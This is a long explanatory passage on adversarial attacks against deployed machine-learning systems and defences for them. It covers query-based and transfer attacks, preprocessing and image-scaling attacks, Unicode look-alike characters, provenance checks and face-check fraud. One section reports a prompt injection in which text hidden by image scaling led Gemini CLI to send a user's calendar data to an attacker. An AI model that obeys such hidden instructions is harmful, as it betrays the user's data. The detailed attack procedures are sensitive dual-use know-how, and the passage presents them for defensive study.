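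Rate limits and prices can make an attack that relies on queries slow and expensive. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) mentions a commercial image service that allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, a single step of the attack would take 2.8 hours, and 20 steps would take more than two days. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) quotes another service's price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the 20 steps would cost more than $14,000 for one altered photograph.

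Attackers can avoid most of the queries needed to estimate a full gradient because they do not need the whole gradient. *ZOO* (2017) updates randomly chosen coordinates without first estimating the gradient for all of them, and its rough estimates still produced very high success rates. Even so, according to Ilyas and colleagues, earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers took millions of queries.

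Their own method, natural evolution strategies (NES), changes all the values at once. The attacker draws an array *u*ᵢ of random numbers, adds a small multiple *σ* of it to the image, subtracts the same multiple from the image, and compares the two scores. After *n* such pairs, the estimate is

*g* = (1 / 2*nσ*) · Σ [*F*(*x* + *σu*ᵢ) − *F*(*x* − *σu*ᵢ)] *u*ᵢ.

Each pair of queries measures how steeply the score rises in one random direction. The attacker then adds the directions together, giving more weight to the steeper ones. The sum points roughly along the gradient, because the components in that direction add up while the others tend to cancel.

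The linear model shows how much this saves. Suppose it has 150,528 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01. About 2,400 random pairs, or 4,800 queries, are enough to get the signs of 55 per cent of the weights right. That is roughly a sixtieth of the cost of measuring every coordinate, and it gives a tenth of the full effect. But with this many inputs and a budget of 0.01, the full effect is a shift of 15 in the score, so a tenth of it is still 1.5. (Ordinary scores would have a standard deviation of about 1, on the same rough assumptions as before.)

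### Queries that return scores

Ilyas and colleagues combined natural evolution strategies with projected gradient descent to attack Inception v3, a widely used classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried to make the classifier give each photograph a randomly chosen wrong label, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 (about 13 of the 255 brightness steps). They succeeded with 99.2 per cent of the photographs, using a median of 11,550 queries, which would cost about $28 at the price they quote.

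Ilyas and colleagues also tested a service that returns a score for the top label only. An attacker who starts from the original photograph then learns nothing about the target label, because it is not the top one. They therefore started from a picture of the target class and moved it gradually towards the original, keeping the target label on top throughout. The success rate fell to 93.6 per cent, and the median number of queries rose to 49,624.

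An untargeted attack can take far fewer queries, and it does not need to estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, which keeps any random change that helps and discards the rest. It first covers the photograph with thin vertical stripes, each of which raises or lowers the colour values by the full amount allowed. It then picks a square at random, shifts the colours inside it to the upper or lower limit, and checks whether the correct label's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk. The squares become smaller as the search continues.

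On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 0.05 in the maximum norm and at most 10,000 queries each, the attack failed on 0.3 per cent for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. It averaged 197 queries for Inception v3, 73 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was 1, so the opening stripes were usually enough. Under a Euclidean budget of 5, the attack failed on 7.1 per cent of photographs for Inception v3 and averaged 1,100 queries when it succeeded.

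Much of the attack's efficiency comes from changing pixels in squares. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. Networks like this one begin by applying small square filters to patches of the image, and a solid square of changed pixels completely covers more of those patches than any other shape of the same area.

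Random search also exposed a weakness in tests that rely on gradients. Around some images, a network's gradient is flat or misleading even though a small change would make the network misclassify the image. Researchers call this gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues had trained a digit classifier to resist changes measured in the maximum norm, and thought that it also resisted fairly large changes in the Euclidean norm. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0 per cent, while Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, reduced it to 2.4 per cent. Knowing the parameters is therefore worth most to an attacker who doesn't rely on the gradient alone.

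### Queries that return only labels

If the service returns only a label, a small change to the image usually leaves that label the same. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gets around this with the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, or a picture of the target class if the attack is targeted. The attack then makes random changes that bring the image closer to the original photograph, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. The image moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers until it can get no closer to the original.

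The changes it found for ResNet-50 were about as small as those from the best gradient-based attacks, but it needed about 1.2 million queries per image, compared with 44 passes through the network for one of the gradient-based attacks. Most of those queries went into final refinements. In one example, the altered photograph already looked clearly like a cat to a person after about 10,000 queries, while the model still classified it as a dalmatian.

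Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, which had seemed to reduce the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The Boundary Attack needed changes of fairly similar size with and without distillation, because distillation had hidden the gradient but left misclassified inputs about as close to the original ones as before.

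HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues devised, gets more out of each label. It repeats three steps:

1. It finds the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the distance between an image that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong.
2. It sends out random probes from that point and averages them, counting a probe as positive if the label is wrong and negative if it is right. The average points roughly along the gradient.
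3. It moves in that direction, then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, HopSkipJump reached a median Euclidean distance from the original of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. These distances correspond to typical changes of about six, one and a half, and half a brightness step per pixel value. The Boundary Attack was still at 31.95 after 5,000 queries and reached 2.71 after 20,000. Targeted attacks were much slower, and even HopSkipJump was still at 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

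The maximum-norm version of HopSkipJump allows a rough comparison with Square Attack. After 1,000 queries, its median change for ResNet-50 was 0.057, just above the budget of 0.05 that Square Attack met with a median of 11 queries. Hiding the scores therefore increased the number of queries needed about a hundredfold, though the two teams used different photographs.

Five results for Inception v3 show the same pattern. All of them used ImageNet photographs and a budget of 0.05 in the maximum norm.

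| What the attacker sees | Goal | Success | Queries per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Any wrong label | 99.9% | 20 on average, on a private copy | *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* |
| All scores | Any wrong label | 99.7% | Median 24 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| All scores | A chosen label | 99.2% | Median 11,550 | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Top label and its score | A chosen label | 93.6% | Median 49,624 | Ilyas and colleagues |
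| Top label only | A chosen label | 90% | Median 2.7 million | Ilyas and colleagues |

The figure of 2.7 million dates from 2018, and label-only attacks now need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions at the same distance instead of locating the boundary exactly. If only one of them deceives the model, that direction is the better one. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) say in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that with enough queries, an attacker who sees only labels can do as well as one who knows the parameters.

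*Input threats*, a guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, gives a rule of thumb that evasion takes thousands of queries without knowledge of the model and about ten times fewer with full knowledge. Given the evidence above, this looks too coarse. The first estimate is a hundred times too high for an untargeted attack on a classifier that returns scores, and may be far too low for a targeted attack on one that returns labels. The second could mislead an operator who watches for repeated queries, because an attacker with full knowledge may send only one.

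### Attacks made on another model

A transfer attack avoids repeated queries to the target. The attacker computes an adversarial example on a substitute model that they own, then submits it to the target. This can work because models that learn the same task from similar data often make the same mistakes. If it worked reliably, hiding a model would provide very little protection.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much the choice of substitute matters. They attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD, calculated in turn on three different networks:

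- On the target itself, the attack reduced accuracy from 87.3 to 50.0 per cent.
- On a twin that they had trained separately in the same way, it reduced accuracy to 64.2 per cent.
- On a network of the same design with ordinary training, it reduced accuracy only to 86.0 per cent.

Attacks built using the twin did about three-fifths as much damage as attacks built using the real parameters, while those built using the ordinary network did almost none. A substitute evidently has to resemble the target in more than its design. But the target was hardened, so the result may not hold for ordinary models.

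Goodfellow and colleagues had found a different pattern with handwritten digits. Adversarial examples made using an ordinary network caused an error rate of 19.6 per cent on a hardened one, slightly more than the 17.9 per cent caused by examples made using the hardened network's own gradient. Examples made using the hardened network caused an error rate of 40.9 per cent on the ordinary one, less than half the rate caused by examples made using the ordinary network's own gradient.

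Other evidence on how well attacks transfer is also mixed. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples made on substitute models do not always transfer, especially when the attack is targeted. Brendel and colleagues cite work in which examples made on several substitutes together succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time in some settings. They also report that a defence trained on such examples stopped nearly every attack in a 2017 competition.

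An attacker without a suitable substitute can try to train one on the target's answers, but this again requires querying the target. In 2017 Brendel and colleagues thought nobody had yet shown this to work for images more complex than digits. A substitute that transfers only partly can still be useful, because its gradient can guide the random moves of a label-only attack. Chen and colleagues say this significantly reduces the number of queries.

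All of these transfer results are from 2017 or earlier, and most involve small classifiers. They don't show how often an image made on an open multimodal model of 2026 would fool a closed one. Transfer may be more common today because many applications are built on models published by a small number of developers, as *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) describes. Two products built on the same image encoder may well share its errors, even if their owners never publish anything. Operators should test their own models with examples made on the most similar public models before taking the 86.0 per cent as reassurance.

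Hiding a model therefore protects it only partly. Hiding the parameters while returning scores protects it very little, as Square Attack showed. Hiding the scores as well greatly increases the number of queries an attack needs, but this only hinders attackers who have to rely on queries.

### How the input boundary changes the attacker's position

The operator chooses much of this access when designing the interface. Judging by the table, returning only the top score is a weak compromise. It raised the number of queries needed for the targeted attack about fourfold, while removing that last score raised it another 54-fold. If honest users need only a label, returning the score helps attackers without helping those users.

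The input format also matters, much more for some attacks than for others. Chen and colleagues set the size of HopSkipJump's probes to the current distance from the original divided by the number of values in the input. At a distance of 9.75, a probe changes a typical value by less than 0.0000002 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the smallest step in an 8-bit image file is 0.0039. If the attacker has to save every probe as an ordinary image, rounding removes nearly all the differences between probes. Larger probes can survive rounding, but they may give a less accurate direction. An interface that accepts raw arrays of decimal numbers lets the attacker avoid this problem.

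Square Attack works through ordinary image files because it changes values by about 13 brightness steps at a time, which such files preserve. To hinder it, the operator would have to accept only pictures that a camera has just taken. The attacker could then no longer set single pixels and would have to take a new photograph for each query. Slight changes in light between photographs would hide small differences in score. The attacker could still calculate a change elsewhere and print it.

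These precautions fail when the model is public. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that anyone can attack a public model locally and then use the result on the deployed system, as the researchers did with Gmail's file router. OWASP likewise warns that hiding scores and restricting access may not help when attackers have the same model or a similar one. A public model that the operator has trained further is somewhere between a public model and a private one. Mądry and colleagues did not test such adapted copies, but their results suggest that the amount and kind of further training would matter.

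These figures give a rough idea of how long an attack on the imaginary insurer would take. The garages' API returns a label and a confidence score. If a garage can send 5,000 pictures a day, 49,624 queries would take ten days. Without the score, the 2018 attack's 2.7 million queries would take about 18 months, but that is probably an overestimate. The insurer's model has only three labels instead of 1,000, which makes the fraudster's target label easier to reach, and a newer label-only attack might need only a few thousand queries. A garage could send those in a day, so besides removing the score, the insurer would also need a much lower limit on attempts. At the app's 20 attempts a day, 5,000 queries would take 250 days from a single account.

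## Checking the form of an input and what preprocessing does to it

An attacker who can exploit the software that prepares a model's inputs may need far fewer queries than one who attacks the model itself. Before the insurer's image model reads a photograph, other programs receive the file, decode it, turn it upright and shrink it. Any of these programs may change what the picture shows, or fail on a file its programmers did not expect.

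Seven checks deal with these problems. They should run in the order below, because a conversion can undo what an earlier check established.

| Check | What it stops | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit before decoding | Huge files, and small files that expand into huge pictures | The server runs out of memory and honest uploads time out |
| Strict format | Anything other than the few file types the service needs | Error logs mention decoders that nobody knew were in use |
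| Safe decoding | Files built to crash or take over the decoder | The decoder crashes on particular files, or an intruder gets in unnoticed |
| Conversion to one canonical form | Files that different programs display differently | The same photograph gets one label through the app and another through the API |
| Type and range checks | Missing, infinite or impossible values | The model gives confident answers to meaningless inputs |
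| Consistency between fields | Values that are valid alone but not together | The insurer pays for an accident dated before the policy began |
| Inspection of the final array or tokens | Changes that preprocessing itself has made | Staff who open the file cannot understand the model's answer |

### Opening the file

The size limit has to cover the picture's dimensions as well as the file size. A 20,000 × 20,000 pixel picture takes up 1.2 gigabytes in memory, but if it is all one colour, it fits in a PNG file of less than two megabytes. The server should read the width and height from the start of the file and reject an oversized picture before setting aside memory for it.

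A service should judge an image's format by the file's contents rather than its name, and accept only the formats it needs. Many imaging libraries read dozens of formats and choose the decoder automatically, so a service that needs only JPEGs may be exposing decoders for formats its engineers don't know about.

Decoders are risky because they rely on lengths and sizes stated in the file, which an attacker can falsify. Suppose the row length stated in a file is 100 pixels, but the rows contain 200. A carelessly written decoder may reserve memory for the short rows and then write the long ones, overwriting adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the overwritten bytes can crash the server or, at worst, run their own code on it without having to deceive the model. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions that attackers can also use such flaws to make a system fail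 to recognise an image.

In 2025 Trail of Bits, a security company, disclosed two memory-corruption bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which receives requests and runs models on them. Outsiders could reach both bugs over a network. Because serving software like Triton also reads untrusted data, an operator needs to secure more than the image decoder. Updates fix known flaws. To limit the damage from unknown ones, the operator can run each decoder in a separate process with little memory, a time limit and no access to customers' records. If a malicious file crashes that process, the service loses only that photograph.

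Two correctly working programs can produce different pictures from the same file. Phones often store a photograph sideways, with a note that the viewer should turn it. An assessor's screen follows the note, but a decoder that ignores it gives the model a sideways picture of the car. PNG files can also mark a pixel as transparent and still store a colour for it. A person sees the white page behind the pixel, while a program that discards the transparency reads the stored colours, which may form another picture. Converting each photograph once to a canonical form removes these differences, for example by making it upright and opaque with three 8-bit colour values per pixel. The later checks and the model should all read that version.

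### Checking the values

Range checks matter most where an interface accepts raw numbers. In the linear example, each weight was 0.01 and each input lay between 0 and 1. If nothing enforces that range, an attacker can set a single input to 1,000 and add 10 to the score, ten times as much as raising all 10,000 inputs by 0.01 would add.

The wording of the rule also matters. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another value is false. A rule that rejects values below 0 or above 1 therefore lets it through, while a rule that accepts only values from 0 to 1 stops it.

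For forms and stored features, engineers collect such rules in a schema, which lists the expected fields and the type and permitted values of each. The insurer's schema might require a date of loss and a whole number of earlier claims between 0 and 100. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that errors in input data can cancel out the benefits of a faster or more accurate model, and that companies should treat the data as an important production asset. A typical error would be accidental, such as when a database starts storing amounts in pence instead of pounds. The new amounts are still numbers, so only a tight range or a comparison with another field would catch the change.

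Tight rules also raise false alarms, which staff learn to ignore. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, tested a new validation method on data from a large technology company. Its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. But this is evidence about corrupted data rather than attacks, and a fraudster can fill in a form that fits the schema.

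### How shrinking a picture can replace it

Engineers can easily omit the last check in the table, because the array seems to be only a smaller copy of the photograph. Suppose a program shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side by the nearest-neighbour method, which copies one source pixel for each pixel of the result. It uses every fourth row and column, so it reads one pixel in 16. An attacker who sets those 65,536 pixels controls the whole small picture. The other 983,040 pixels dominate what a person sees at full size, and they can show something else.

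Xiao and colleagues automated this trick, which researchers call an image-scaling attack. If *S* is the full-size photograph and *T* the small picture that the attacker wants the model to receive, the attack finds the change *δ* that solves

minimise ‖*δ*‖² subject to |scale(*S* + *δ*) − *T*| ≤ *τ* at every pixel.

Here *τ* is a small tolerance, which Xiao and colleagues set at 1 per cent of the brightness range. The model does not appear in the formula, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the size of the scaled image, and does not need the model's gradients or scores.

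Xiao and colleagues showed how to discover the size to which a service scales its input images and the scaling method it uses. They considered 600 combinations of 100 sizes, two imaging libraries and three scaling methods. Each test image contained four hidden pictures, of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat, and each picture would appear under only one combination. The label the service returned therefore showed which combination it used, and 150 test images covered all 600.

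They then hid a picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things and submitted the results to four commercial image-recognition services. The Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent services labelled every photograph as a sheep or a goat. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60 per cent as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began to fix it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

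Preparation took at most 150 queries, after which each image needed only one attempt, compared with thousands or more for a label-only attack on the model itself. Unlike attacks that use a weak boundary to exploit errors the model already has, image-scaling attacks would work even on a perfectly robust model, which would label the hidden sheep instead of the photograph.

Cropping or blurring the photograph before shrinking it can spoil the attack, unless the attacker knows about that step and allows for it. The attack also requires a photograph considerably larger than the model's input, and a dark picture is hard to hide in a bright one without leaving visible dots.

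### Which scaling methods are safe

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced these attacks to the fact that most scaling methods do not use all source pixels equally. A method computes each pixel of the result as a weighted average over a small window of the source. If the window is *σ* pixels wide and the program shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of *β*, the share of source pixels that count is at most

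*r* = *σ*² / *β*².

Nearest-neighbour scaling has a window of 1, which gives the figure of one pixel in 16 above. In the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow that Quiring and colleagues examined, bilinear scaling had a window of 2 and bicubic scaling a window of 4, whatever the reduction. When *β* is 4, bilinear scaling therefore reads at most a quarter of the pixels, and bicubic scaling up to all of them. Larger photographs make the attack easier, because these methods read a smaller share of their pixels. If the insurer's model takes 224 × 224 pixels and a phone takes pictures of 4,032 × 3,024, each pixel of the result corresponds to 243 pixels of the source. Bilinear scaling would read at most four of them, or 1.6 per cent.

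Pillow, another common library, widens the window as the reduction grows, except in its nearest-neighbour method. Quiring and colleagues tested whether 36 people could spot the hidden picture in attack images. With reductions of more than fivefold, participants missed it in most images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow but always spotted it in those made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. Pillow was still not safe by default, because it used nearest-neighbour scaling when programmers called it directly without choosing another method. Libraries change, so an operator should test the exact version and settings in use.

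Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight. In a 4 × 4 block, changing one pixel from black to white moves the result by 16 brightness steps instead of 255. Area scaling takes longer and can blur details. The altered pixels still leave faint traces, which in the experiments were too weak to produce the label the attacker wanted but sometimes caused a different wrong label.

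Their other remedy repairs the photograph before shrinking it. A filter finds the pixels that the scaling method will read and replaces each with the median of the neighbours that the method will not read. An attacker has to change about half the pixels in a neighbourhood to control its median, and changing that many makes the hidden picture visible. The filter's running time grows with the square of the reduction factor, so Quiring and colleagues also offer a faster version that uses a randomly chosen neighbour instead of the median.

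They claimed that their defence stops every variant of the attack. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, agree that such defences prevent an attacker from hiding a whole picture, but found that most of them still let the attacker hide a small adversarial perturbation. They adapted HopSkipJump, the label-only attack, to concentrate its changes on the pixels that scaling preserves, so it needed less visible change for the same number of queries. The median filter slowed the search at first, because a median stops responding once a value has changed far enough. For example, increasing the 2 in 1, 2 and 3 raises the median to 3 but no further. They overcame this by using a kind of average in place of the median when estimating the gradient.

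Their attack still benefited from the scaling step under four of five defences: the median filter and three detectors from *Decamouflage* (2020). Only the random filter prevented this, and area scaling was not among the five. Operators should therefore test any of these defences together with the model, since a defence that stops an attacker from hiding a whole image may still let the attacker use scaling to hide smaller changes.

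Some researchers have considered the original attack a minor problem. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) calls it easy to detect and defeat, and notes that only some popular platforms are vulnerable by default. In a 2020 announcement from TU Braunschweig, Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's colleagues, said nobody had reported a real attack. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reported detectors that reliably caught attacks on the whole picture, even when the attacker knew about the detectors.

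### The same attack on systems built around language models

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes the attack working again, on products that had apparently not adopted these remedies. These were several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and Genspark, an AI service. The hidden picture consisted of text, which the model followed as an instruction. The researchers used the attack on Gemini CLI, a command-line tool, to send a user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. This also depended on a configuration that let the model use a connected service without asking the user. The article reports demonstrations but no success rates, so it is unclear how often the attack failed.

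The researchers chose photographs with large dark areas and brightened the pixels to which bicubic scaling gives the most weight. In the reduced copy, the background turned red and the letters stayed black. Users could not easily notice this because Gemini CLI showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size photograph while the model received the reduced one.

Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable scaling algorithm. Instead, it recommends that operators limit the dimensions of uploads and avoid shrinking them, show users what the model receives, and require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This is stricter than Quiring and colleagues' advice, but the two teams considered different targets. A trace too faint to pass for a sheep might still be legible as text. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*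 (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, extends the idea to audio conversion, so audio is also worth examining after preprocessing.

The insurer can't follow all of the stricter advice, because a 224 × 224 picture is too small for a legible number plate, so the plate reader and the damage model can't share one array. If the insurer reads the plate from the full-size photograph and sends a reduced copy to the damage model, a fraudster could submit a picture of their own undamaged car with a wreck hidden in it. The plate reader would identify the right car, but the damage model would receive a picture of a wreck. The insurer should use area scaling for the damage model, store the reduced copy, and show it to assessors beside the original.

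### Characters that people and models read differently

Text has a similar gap between what a person sees and what the model receives. Computers identify characters by numbers defined in the Unicode standard, and characters with different numbers can look identical, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Unicode also includes invisible characters and characters that change the order in which text appears.

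If somebody inserts an invisible zero-width space into "damage", a reader still sees one word, but a tokeniser may split it into "dam", an unknown symbol and "age". A similar trick can defeat a simpler check, such as a blocklist. A garage that the insurer has blocked could write its name with one lookalike Cyrillic letter. A clerk would still recognise the name, but the software would find no match.

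The best-known study of this problem is *Bad Characters*, by Boucher and colleagues. According to *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), they caused errors in various language-processing systems by using look-alike characters, invisible characters, and control characters that reorder or delete text. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied their method to systems that check claims against written evidence, searching for the few character changes that most reduced a classifier's score for the correct answer. These changes often fell on names and main verbs important to the claim, and they also made the evidence harder to retrieve. *Invisible Threats* (2023) cites an earlier demonstration that zero-width characters made Google Translate and similar commercial tools give wrong results.

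Current language models cope better with look-alike characters, though unevenly. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to write exam questions that students could read and chatbots could not. Popular models recognised many of the look-alike characters and recovered the originals, but failed on others, including one variant of the digit 7 that people read easily.

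Normalisation, the conversion of text to a canonical form, removes much of the problem, but no single operation is enough. NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure, replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones. It does not change the Cyrillic "а", which is a separate letter, so the operator needs a table of look-alikes to catch it. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes two that the Unicode Consortium publishes, one of characters meant to have the same shape and one of characters that people often confuse. Invisible and control characters need a separate rule that deletes or flags them.

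All of these operations can damage legitimate text. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, to keep certain letters apart within a word, so deleting it causes spelling mistakes. Removing direction controls can disrupt the display of Arabic or Hebrew beside English. Replacing Cyrillic letters with their Latin look-alikes turns the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, into the English "cop". Even NFKC turns "m²" into "m2".

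An operator with customers in many languages could instead flag words that mix scripts, as the blocked garage's name would, and delete invisible characters only where the surrounding script does not use them. Some legitimate brand names will still trigger the rule, so a person should review flagged letters instead of the system rejecting them automatically. The filter and the model must also receive the same version of the text. If only the filter receives the normalised copy, the characters that the operator meant to remove still reach the model.

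Normalisation also has to follow the last step that produces text. Xiao and colleagues mention an attack on PDF files in which altered fonts hide information from human readers. The insurer could defend against this by using optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into characters, on an image of the page. But *Invisible Threats* examines a tampered OCR program that adds invisible characters to its output.

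### Well-formed inputs that still deceive the model

A photograph can pass all seven checks and still be adversarial. Suppose a fraudster has a copy of the insurer's damage model and calculates a change of a few brightness steps for each value in its 224 × 224 input array. So that the change survives area scaling, the fraudster applies each value's change to every source pixel in the block that the program will average. If every pixel in a block becomes three steps brighter, so does the average. The file is still an ordinary JPEG of permitted size, its values lie between 0 and 255, and the array looks the same as the photograph. Rounding and compression may weaken the change.

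Evtimov and colleagues compare input checks for models with those for web forms, which strip certain characters before the text reaches a database. Programmers can list those characters because they know which ones the database treats as commands. No such list exists for pixel values, since any value from 0 to 255 can occur in a legitimate photograph. Checks on a model's inputs would also accept an unaltered photograph of somebody else's wrecked car.

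## Checking where an input comes from, and what a genuine sensor can still be shown

To catch a photograph of somebody else's wrecked car, the insurer needs provenance, which is evidence of where the photograph came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. Even good provenance doesn't show whether the scene was genuine, so the insurer needs a separate control for each of these three questions.

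| Question | Control | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Logins, or secret keys in each garage's software | Anything sent with a stolen password or by a dishonest employee |
| Did anyone alter it on the way? | Signatures made at capture, and protected connections | An accurate recording of a fake scene |
| Is the thing in front of the sensor what it seems? | Checks for prints, screens, masks and generated faces | Fakes unlike those used to develop the checks |

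### Logins and signatures

A login ties each photograph to an account, so the insurer can exclude strangers, count each sender's queries and cut off a garage that cheats. But the login provides no information about the picture itself, and an attacker needs only one careless or dishonest employee across the 400 garages.

The device that captures a file can sign it to show that the file is intact. The device computes a short fingerprint of the file's bytes and combines it with a private key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. If a single byte changes, the check fails. The insurer must therefore check the signature before turning the photograph upright or converting it, which would change the bytes.

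A signature does not expire, so a fraudster could resubmit a signed photograph from an old claim. To prevent this, the server can issue a new random number for each claim, and the phone signs that number together with the new photograph.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what cryptographic tools and AI can do for each other, describes C2PA, an industry standard under which a camera or editing program attaches signed statements about a file's origin and later edits. Some projects also record these statements on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to change. Allen and colleagues warn that recording a statement this way protects it from tampering but does not ensure that it is true.

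### Accepting only data from named sources

Much of the evidence given to models originally comes from another organisation's website. A loan applicant, for example, usually downloads or photographs bank statements and uploads them to the lender, who cannot be certain they are authentic.

TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, assures the applicant that a statement came from the bank, but doesn't let the applicant prove this to a third party. The browser and the bank's server share the key that protects each message, so the applicant could also have produced the message.

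In *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, Juels and Koushanfar (2024) propose to close this gap with "protected pipelines", or props. In their example, Bob wants a loan from PrivaLoan, which accepts documents only from approved banks and brokers.

1. Bob uses PrivaLoan's app to log in to his bank and fetch his statement, *X*.
2. A tool called a privacy-preserving oracle establishes that *X* came from the bank's website. It can do this without any change to the bank's servers.
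3. The app runs PrivaLoan's model, *M*, on the statement and produces a decision, *Y*.
4. The app sends PrivaLoan the decision with a proof that *Y* = *M*(*X*) for some authentic *X*. PrivaLoan never sees the statement itself.

The oracle must keep Bob from using the TLS key to forge a statement. One design fetches the page inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and signs a report of which program it ran. Another splits the key between Bob and the oracle as the connection is set up, so that neither holds all of it. In a simpler variant of the second design, Bob's traffic passes through the oracle, which records what the bank sent.

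Step 4 also depends on what Juels and Koushanfar call a pinned model. PrivaLoan has to know which model ran and with what settings, or Bob could substitute a model that approves everyone.

In the example, the model runs on Bob's phone, which in effect publishes it and gives Bob white-box access. He can calculate which statement would win approval, but he still has to get his bank to issue it. Allen and colleagues describe a version called the secure inference pipeline, which keeps the model in a trusted execution environment that can be in the cloud. Bob's software first checks a signed attestation of which program is running there, then sends the data over an encrypted channel. The lender receives the decision and a certificate listing the data sources and the model.

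Their example of an attack is a PDF bank statement with hidden content that inflates the applicant's assets. The model reads this content, but a loan officer cannot see it and OCR does not pick it up, so a lender could stop the trick more simply with OCR. The pipeline is more valuable against a forgery that looks perfect to everyone, because it would reject any document that Bob supplied himself.

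### What the lender still has to trust

A props proof is only as good as the parts that produce it. For trusted execution environments, Allen and colleagues list several weaknesses:

- The manufacturer could secretly help somebody produce valid certificates for a fake environment.
- The designs protect against hostile software but not against somebody with physical access to the machine. In an attack called TEE.Fail, researchers exploited this by tapping the connection between processor and memory.
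- Mistakes in the hardware can break even the intended protection. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak let ordinary software extract secrets and forge certificates.

Physical access matters most if the protected processor is in Bob's own phone, since Bob has a reason to cheat. If the processor is in a data centre, the lender has to trust the cloud company instead. Oracles that split the key don't need special hardware, but they suit only fairly simple statements, such as that a credit score is above 700. The variant that routes traffic through the oracle is more efficient, but an attacker who can divert internet traffic may defeat it.

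A mathematical proof of the model's whole calculation could replace trusted hardware, but producing one is still too slow for large models. Allen and colleagues cite proving times of about a minute for networks of only 18 million parameters. By comparison, protected graphics processors added less than 7 per cent to the running time of a language model with 8 billion parameters.

Bob can also influence what the approved source contains. An oracle shows that a statement came from the bank, but the bank accurately records whatever Bob does with his account. He could borrow money from a friend for a week to raise his balance, or ask the friend to label a payment "salary". If he can write free text into payment references, he may even be able to insert an adversarial example. Juels and Koushanfar let users redact data before sending it, so Bob could also remove the page that lists his debts unless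 PrivaLoan accepts only redactions that it has approved.

Restricting inputs in this way should make an attack harder, because an attacker who can choose only among real bank transactions has far less freedom than one who can edit a PDF, but how much harder is unknown. Juels and Koushanfar report no experiments, and Allen and colleagues list the lack of good security measures for such restricted inputs as an open research question. For the imaginary insurer, props could authenticate the prices of parts on suppliers' websites, unless someone has broken into a supplier's site. They can't authenticate the dent, because no bank or government website holds a trustworthy picture of it.

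### False video fed to a face check

When the evidence has to come from a camera, attackers can replace the camera's output (an injection attack) or put something false in front of the lens (a presentation attack).

The Chinese invoice fraud for which Raff and colleagues recommended stronger proof of identity was an injection attack. According to ID Tech Wire, the criminals obtained high-quality photographs of faces and used a basic app to make the faces appear to blink, nod and open their mouths. They then used a special phone, sold for 1,650 yuan, to replace the live camera feed with these videos. The videos passed the liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera, even though nobody was there.

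The size of the loss is less clear. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the fake tax invoices totaled $76.2 million. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, dates the scheme from 2018 and records that the fraudsters collected $77 million. That figure may overstate their gains, because the face value of an invoice is not what a criminal makes from it.

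An encrypted connection would not have prevented this, because the false video was substituted on the phone, before encryption.

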